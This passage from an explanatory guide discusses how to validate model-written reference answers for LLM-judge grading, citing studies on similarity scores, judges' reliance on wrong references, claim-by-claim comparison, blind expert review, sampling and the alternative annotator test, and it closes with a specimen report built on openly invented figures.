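The bottom of the table suggests that similarity scores are a poor guide to how well a reference works for grading. The researchers made the wrong references by altering human ones while keeping their style, so these probably resembled the originals much more than the random references did. Yet the judges did much better with the random ones. Similarly, the altered rice answer would probably mislead an LLM judge more than the off-question answer would, even though the altered answer has a much higher ROUGE score.

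Similarity scores were also a poor way to grade answers, even with human-written references. In the paired task, choosing the answer more similar to the reference gave a kappa of 0.26 with ROUGE and 0.38 with the best of three encoders, while the LLM judges' kappas ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

### Editing a model's references

If correctness is what matters, a person could correct the model's references instead of writing new ones. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tried this on 319 pairs of answers in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone. GPT-4o wrote a reference for each instruction and then used it to choose the better answer. An expert revised 23 of the references without seeing the answers or knowing which ones people had preferred. GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with its own references, and 88.4% after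 the expert's revisions.

The gain of 1.6 points is about five pairs. All 23 references came from pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits could raise its score far more easily than lower it. Editing 23 randomly chosen references might have changed almost nothing. Three other judges gained 1.8 or 1.9 points from the same edits, which is somewhat better evidence because the researchers hadn't selected the pairs by those judges' mistakes.

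The experiment suggests that correcting a small share of references can be worthwhile if the builder knows which ones to correct. The researchers knew because they had human preferences for every pair, but a builder may have none. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a University of New Hampshire blog post, warns that people who correct a model's evaluation material can end up rubber-stamping it.

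### Ranking retrieval systems

Synthetic tests may rank some kinds of systems well and others badly, as van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx found in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025). They studied RAG systems, which look up documents before answering. For each of four document collections, they used about 100 human questions with reference answers and another 100 pairs that GPT-4o wrote from the same documents.

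In the first experiment, the systems differed only in how they retrieved text, for example whether they used up to one, five or ten passages. In the second, they differed in the language model that wrote the answers. The researchers ranked the systems on the human and synthetic tests and calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings. These are averages over the four collections:

| Score used for ranking | Different retrieval settings | Different language models |
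|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.84 | −0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 | −0.30 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness to the retrieved text | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The synthetic tests ranked retrieval settings much as the human tests did, but were nearly useless for comparing language models. For one company's sales documents, ROUGE ranked the language models in exactly opposite orders on the synthetic and human tests. However, each comparison included only four or five systems, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance.

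The questions changed along with the references, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the references. The synthetic questions were generally simpler and more specific. The rankings of language models still differed under the last two scores in the table, which don't use a reference answer, so the references can't fully explain the differences. For the two company collections, the human references were chatbot answers that people had edited.

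### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A wrong reference affects grades differently depending on whether the judge follows it. Suppose the reference says that cooked rice keeps for a week. A judge that follows it will fail the answer "one day" and pass "one week", both wrongly. A judge that ignores it may mark both answers correctly, but its marks then depend on its own information. If that information is wrong or out of date, the judge could also reject a correct reference.

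Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges deliberately wrong references for factual questions. Some were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible wrong answers from GPT-5. The judges had to grade by the reference, so the study counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the false reference.

When SciQ, a set of science questions, was given random wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop was steepest for answers that matched the wrong reference, because judges often rejected them. GPT-5 followed the references much more consistently, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

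When a reference contained a plausible error, GPT-4o graded in line with it 77% of the time on SciQ and 84% to 90% of the time on the other sets. Mistakes in synthetic references are more likely to be plausible than random, so a builder can't count on the judge to catch them.

The judge is even less likely to reject a wrong reference if it makes the same mistake itself. When the wrong reference was the judge's own answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. A model that both writes the references and grades the answers may therefore put its own errors into the references and then accept them when grading.

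Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random references on SciQ, more direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. With plausible references, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 points to 17.8.

The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study mostly followed wrong references, so they marked many correct answers wrong. In a few cases, a judge identified the error in the reference and graded the answer correctly.

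A judge that doesn't use the references also undermines the swap test. It gives similar marks whichever set it receives, so even bad synthetic references would look harmless. The builder can check for this by adding some deliberately wrong references. If the marks hardly change, the judge isn't using the references.

### Could references favour the model family that wrote them?

References from one family of models could favour that family in two ways. Related models may share mistakes, so if a reference wrongly states that rice keeps for a week, a related model that gives the same answer would pass while more accurate models failed. Related models may also use similar wording and include similar amounts of detail, which matters most when a program grades by similarity.

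*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, another University of New Hampshire post, illustrates the circularity with search engines. If relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic search method, BM25 gets a perfect score. Likewise, a model would get a perfect similarity score if its own answers were the references.

There is some evidence of favouritism in less extreme cases. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was particularly large when judges had their own reference or none, and smaller when they had a human-written one. The researchers warn that a model's own references make this self-preference worse than having no reference. However, the same model was judge, reference writer and test-taker, so the study can't show how much a reference would favour models from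 the same family as its writer under an independent judge.

Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that the synthetic data generated by GPT-4o favoured GPT-4o, but they did not test this separately. Cooray and colleagues trained a small model on answers like the references, and it beat GPT-4.1 only on similarity. Resembling the references can therefore raise an answer's similarity score without making the answer better.

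Lin found no bias toward a judge's own model family. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Luna judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886. The Sonnet judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864. Both sets of judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, but the gap was larger for the Luna judges, which is the opposite of what a bias toward their own family would produce.

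Most of these questions had official answers from the exam boards, and none had synthetic references. The study therefore suggests that judge models don't necessarily favour models from their own family when the marking standard is independent. It doesn't test what happens when a model from the judge's family writes the reference.

Another part of Lin's study shows how much influence the writer of a reference has. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed marking criteria but kept the official answers, and the judges agreed as well as before. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers being graded and not from the judges, was 0.880 with the criteria and 0.888 without them. When Lin also removed the official answers, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074.

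The builder could test for family bias directly by adding a second set of synthetic references, written by a different model family. In the invented case, C gained six points more than the other systems. Suppose C belongs to the family that wrote the first set. If the extra six points disappear with the second set, family bias is a likely explanation. If they remain, the cause may be something that model-written references have in common, such as their length.

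### The case for synthetic references

The strongest practical argument for synthetic references is their low cost. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* used DeepSeek-V3 to write references for 60,000 instructions for about $40. Each question in Krumdick and colleagues' finance benchmark took about an hour to create. At that rate, 60,000 questions would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

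Because synthetic references are inexpensive, a test can also include more questions, which lets it cover more topics and give more precise scores. A score of 70% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way with 160 questions, and about 0.9 points with 10,000. But a larger test doesn't correct a consistent error. If the synthetic references raise scores by 9.5 points, scores on a larger test will still be about 9.5 points too high.

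A single model can also write every reference to the same length and level of detail. In van Elburg and colleagues' study, human references averaged 4 words in one collection and 204 in another, while the synthetic ones showed no such differences.

Synthetic references can also make judges more consistent with each other and more accurate. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 11 judges weaker than GPT-4o compared pairs of answers with and without references written by GPT-4o. With the references, the average agreement between two judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Agreement with human choices also rose, from 73.7% to 79.1%, which suggests that the judges were not just following the same wrong references. One judge did slightly worse with the references. References from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models helped too, so the benefit did not depend on one model family.

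The benefit was much smaller when GPT-4o judged with its own references, which raised its accuracy from 86.8% to 87.6% over the same five datasets. Synthetic references may therefore help most when the model that writes them has more knowledge than the judge. A majority vote over judgments made with references from five different models was also slightly more accurate than judging with a single reference (82.3% versus 81.4%).

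Synthetic tests can also rank different models well in some settings. Majurski and Matuszek, for example, report a rank correlation of 0.96. But given van Elburg and colleagues' results, a builder comparing language models has more reason to run the swap test than one who is only tuning a system's retrieval settings.

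## What checks would give stronger evidence?

The builder can compare the two answers claim by claim, use a program to judge whether they mean the same thing, or ask experts to rate both without telling them who wrote which. All three take more work than computing cosine similarity and ROUGE, and all three produce some errors. But they can show what is wrong with a reference so that someone can correct it, whereas swapping the references only shows whether the grades change.

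### Comparing the answers claim by claim

A person or program splits both answers into single claims and marks each one as matched, contradicted or absent from the other answer. Here is a longer pair of rice answers after splitting:

| Subject | Expert reference | Synthetic reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Cool the rice within an hour | Have it cool within 60 minutes | Match |
| Storage | Keep it in the fridge | Refrigerate it | Match |
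| Time limit | Eat it within one day | Eat it within one week | Contradiction |
| Reheating | Reheat it until it steams | Warm it up until steam rises | Match |
| Repeats | Reheat it only once | Never reheat it a second time | Match |
| Container | – | Use an airtight container | Extra |

The expert makes five claims and the synthetic reference has six. Four match, which gives:

- Precision = matched claims ÷ synthetic claims = 4/6, or 0.67
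- Recall = matched claims ÷ expert claims = 4/5, or 0.80
- Contradictions = 1

The contradiction needs its own line because precision and recall count it as one extra claim and one missing claim. If the synthetic reference had left out the time limit and suggested labelling the container instead, both scores would be the same, but the reference would not advise eating week-old rice.

A claim can be correct even if the expert didn't make it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore defines precision as how well outside evidence supports an answer's claims, and recall as how fully the answer covers the relevant facts in documents retrieved for the question. A builder can similarly check a current guideline for every claim that the expert's answer omits or contradicts, which may also show that the expert was wrong.

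The scores depend on how the answers are split into claims. If "use an airtight container" becomes "use a container" and "make sure it is airtight", precision drops to 4/7, or 0.57. In *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím, 2025), two people independently listed the claims worth checking in each of 120 comments on news articles. Their lists averaged about three claims and differed in length by about two. Some of that gap probably came from deciding which claims were worth checking, and a builder can avoid that decision by counting every claim. The same person or program should still split both answers, using written rules and without knowing which answer is which.

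Makaiová and colleagues paired the claims with a program that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity and gives unpaired claims a score of zero. Similarity is useful for this step because a claim with "one day" should be paired with an otherwise matching claim with "one week". A person or a language model then has to decide whether the paired claims agree.

Another option is to fix the list of points in advance. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this in *ExpertLongBench* for 11 professional tasks, such as summarizing legal cases and writing clinical notes. Experts designed or validated a checklist for each task, and a model extracted each answer's content for each item. The checklist for legal summaries alone took more than ten hours of expert time. The models they tested could produce content for over 67% of the required items, but the best model's F1 was 26.8%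 because much of that content was wrong. A synthetic reference could also cover all the right subjects but get much of the content wrong.

Precision and recall also give every claim equal weight. Before seeing the synthetic references, the expert should mark the claims that matter most, such as the time limit, so the builder can report errors in those claims separately. Doing the whole check by hand for 100 pairs would take about 17 hours at ten minutes a pair.

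### Automating the comparison

An entailment model can do part of this checking. It classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Running it in both directions tests whether the two texts mean the same thing.

This is too strict for whole answers. One extra claim breaks entailment in one direction, and one contradiction breaks it in both. The rice answers above would fail in both directions, as would an answer to a different question. A more informative check tests each synthetic claim against the whole expert answer to measure precision, and each expert claim against the whole synthetic answer to measure recall. For the rice answers, this takes 11 short runs of the classifier. The classifier can still mislabel claims, so the builder should compare a sample of its labels with an expert's.

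Ruan and colleagues ran a similar two-way test with GPT-4o. For each checklist item, GPT-4o judged whether the reference contained the model's content and whether the model's answer contained the reference's. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89. But two models can make the same mistake, so agreement with people is better evidence.

For short answers, that agreement can be very high. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied answer matching, in which a language model sees the question and decides whether an answer matches a reference. They measured agreement using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 had a pi of 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 when it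 matched them to one. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 by matching.

The researchers then had models answer questions from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, without seeing the options. People graded 800 responses against the references. The larger matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, and small ones came close. Evaluation with matching cost no more than the multiple-choice version.

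These results apply only to questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed all other questions, which cut the data by more than half. They warn that matching may not work for summaries or for questions with several good answers. They also didn't test whether the matcher would accept a vague answer or one that lists several possibilities.

Later studies of short factual answers found similar agreement. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge given the reference answers matched the human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of answers, depending on which model had written them. *ListQA* (2026) tested list answers, with 3,313 items in all, and the judge's F1 scores correlated at 0.965 with scores based on human labels.

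However, the errors may be mostly in one direction. For the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that people had accepted, and accepted 0.9% that people had rejected. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the reference but less specific. A judge like this would make synthetic references look worse than they are, but would accept few bad ones.

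### Where automatic judges fail

Agreement tends to be lower for long answers. Three judge models in *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, scored the same texts for factual correctness. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.68 for question answering but 0.55 for summaries. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a judge model agreed with researchers 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported individual claims in long reports. Agreement rose to 75% without the claims from one system, which were often unclear. Experts and the judge often chose different claims as the most important, so a check of long answers should give both the same list of claims.

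Judges can also be less reliable on text written by models. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, a judge's scores for the correctness of the result correlated with human scores at 0.76 on human-written answers and 0.62 on model-written ones. A builder should therefore validate a judge on synthetic references as well as expert ones.

The choice of human raters can matter more than the choice of judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did, so the two groups were apparently rating different things. A claim that a judge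 agrees with humans is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says who the raters were.

Planting errors is another way to test a judge, and it doesn't require new human ratings. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) used language models to alter reference texts at six levels, from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and measured how well various scores tracked the severity. For question answering, the resulting ranking of scores often matched a ranking based on human judgments, with correlations above 0.9 in some settings, but the match was much less consistent for summaries and translations. A builder could mix paraphrases of the expert references with copies that each contain one wrong fact, then count how many of each the judge accepts. Someone should first check that the paraphrases are faithful and the errors are real.

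### Blind expert review

The most direct evidence comes from experts who rate both kinds of reference answer without knowing the source. The raters shouldn't have written any of the answers, and they should see them in random order with the same formatting. They should also have a current guideline or other evidence to check the answers against. Without it, they may accept an error that is stated confidently or reject a correct answer that is newer than their training.

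Having raters judge the expert references too provides a baseline. If they reject 6% of the synthetic references, the model has done about as well as the experts if they also reject 5% of the expert references, but worse if they reject none of them.

Raters may still recognize a model's style, since even a simple classifier often can. The builder can ask raters to guess the source of each answer after rating it. If they usually guess correctly, the review was not blind in practice, and the builder should report that.

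The instructions need to define "unacceptable", for example as "contains a false claim or leaves out a warning that could affect someone's safety". Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that agreement with human ratings is weak support for a judge when those ratings are inconsistent, which often happens because researchers define their criteria vaguely or not at all.

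At least two people should rate each answer, because even qualified graders can differ widely. When several reviewers marked the same legal answer in *BenGER*, the highest and lowest marks were 23.9 points apart on average. Their average marks were much more reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84.

Kappa can look poor when nearly every answer is acceptable. Suppose two raters each reject five of 100 answers, and three of those answers are rejected by both. They agree on 96 answers, but they would agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.58. The report should give both percentage agreement and kappa, and explain how the raters settled the four disagreements.

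### Choosing the sample

A small random sample may include very few questions on an important topic. If 4% of the questions are about children's doses, a sample of 50 will include two on average. The builder can instead group the questions by topic and difficulty and draw at random from each group. For their legal summaries, Ruan and colleagues worked with legal researchers to identify what makes a case difficult, such as the length of the documents and the number of appeals.

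Reviewing a larger share of the hard questions gives a better estimate of the error rate where errors are most likely, but the builder must then weight the results by each group's share of the benchmark. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 20% are hard, and experts review 50 of each. If they reject one easy reference (2%) and eight hard ones (16%), the rate in the sample is 9%. The weighted estimate for the whole benchmark is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 16%, or 4.8%.

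Even if 6% of all the references were unacceptable, a random sample of 50 would contain none about 4.5% of the time (0.94 to the power of 50). Finding none in 50 therefore rules out rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 5%, which would mean 100 bad references in a benchmark of 2,000 questions. When a sample contains no unacceptable answers, dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit, which is 3% for 100 answers and 1% for 300.

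This precision takes a lot of expert time. Two raters who review both answers to 100 questions make 400 ratings. At five minutes each, the ratings take about 33 hours, not counting the time other experts need to write the answers.

### The alternative annotator test

If expert time is scarce, the builder may want a language model to do some of the rating. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a way to decide whether that is justified. The test needs at least three people, and usually 50 to 100 items that they and the model have all labelled.

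Suppose experts A, B and C have each labelled 100 claims as matched, contradicted or absent. The test sets A aside and asks, for each claim, whether the model or A agrees better with B and C. If the model does better on 20 claims, A does better on 25, and they tie on 55, then:

- The model is at least as good as A on 75 claims, or 0.75
- A is at least as good as the model on 80 claims, or 0.80

The test allows the model to be slightly worse because it is cheaper. The allowance, ε, is normally 0.2 when the model is compared with experts, 0.15 with trained workers and 0.1 with crowdworkers. A t-test checks whether the model's figure is significantly higher than A's minus ε. In this example, it is when ε is 0.2 (p is about 0.01) but not when ε is 0.1 (p is about 0.23), so the builder should choose ε before seeing the results.

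The test then sets aside B and C in turn, and corrects for testing three times. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, which here means at least two of the three.

Models often fail the test. *AltRA-Test*, a newer version that doesn't need the same people to label every item, tested 18 models on 20 collections of labels and ratings. They passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, because in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. In *BenGER*, a judge passed the original test on human-written legal answers and failed it on model-written ones, but that comparison relied on marks from one expert who did not grade blind.

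The same test could check whether a model can replace an expert in writing references. Three experts and the model would answer the same questions. For each expert, the test would compare how close that expert's answers and the model's answers are to those of the other two experts. Unlike labels, which can be checked for an exact match, written answers need a similarity score, so the limits of those scores would apply here too.

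Calderon and colleagues tried it on short descriptions of tangram pictures, using cosine similarity. Whether Gemini 1.5 Flash passed depended on the encoder:

| Encoder | Share of people beaten | Result |
|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 66% | Pass |
| GIST-Embedding | 62% | Pass |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 42% | Fail |
| UAE-Large | 32% | Fail |

For reference answers, the builder would need a score based on the claims in the answers, such as claim-level F1 with a penalty for contradictions, and would first have to validate it against expert judgments. If three experts each answered the same 50 questions, they would have to write 150 answers. Each question would need six comparisons, three between pairs of experts and three between the model and each expert, for a total of 300.

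Builders with only one expert can use a variant that tests whether the model or a group of non-experts comes closer to the expert. Passing would show that the model is a better choice than those non-experts, but not that it can replace the expert. Neither version can detect an error that the model shares with the people whose answers set the standard.

### A specimen report

Cosine and ROUGE are still useful for choosing which pairs to read first. In this report, with invented figures, the estimated error rate comes from the blind review and would be the same without either score:

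> Model A wrote references for 2,000 food-safety questions. We drew 150 questions at random, in proportion to topic and difficulty, and a food scientist answered them without seeing the synthetic references. A second food scientist answered 50 of them. For screening, we computed cosine similarity (all-mpnet-base-v2) and ROUGE-1 F1. The averages were 0.81 and 0.31 between synthetic and expert references, 0.84 and 0.33 between the two experts, and 0.55 and 0.16 between answers to different questions on the same topic. We read the 15 lowest-scoring pairs first and found two synthetic references that did not address the question. An LLM judge then matched 630 of 900 synthetic claims (precision 0.70) to 630 of 750 expert claims (recall 0.84) and reported 11 contradictions. A food scientist checked 200 of its labels and agreed with 188. The expert's claim matched current guidelines in eight contradictions,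 and the model's did in three. Two other food scientists rated all 300 references against the guidelines without knowing their source. They agreed on 95% (kappa 0.59), and a third settled the rest. The raters rejected nine synthetic references (6%, 95% confidence interval 3% to 11%) and four expert ones (3%). The screening caught only two of the nine. Five of the nine gave a wrong storage time, so a food scientist will check every synthetic reference on storage before release.
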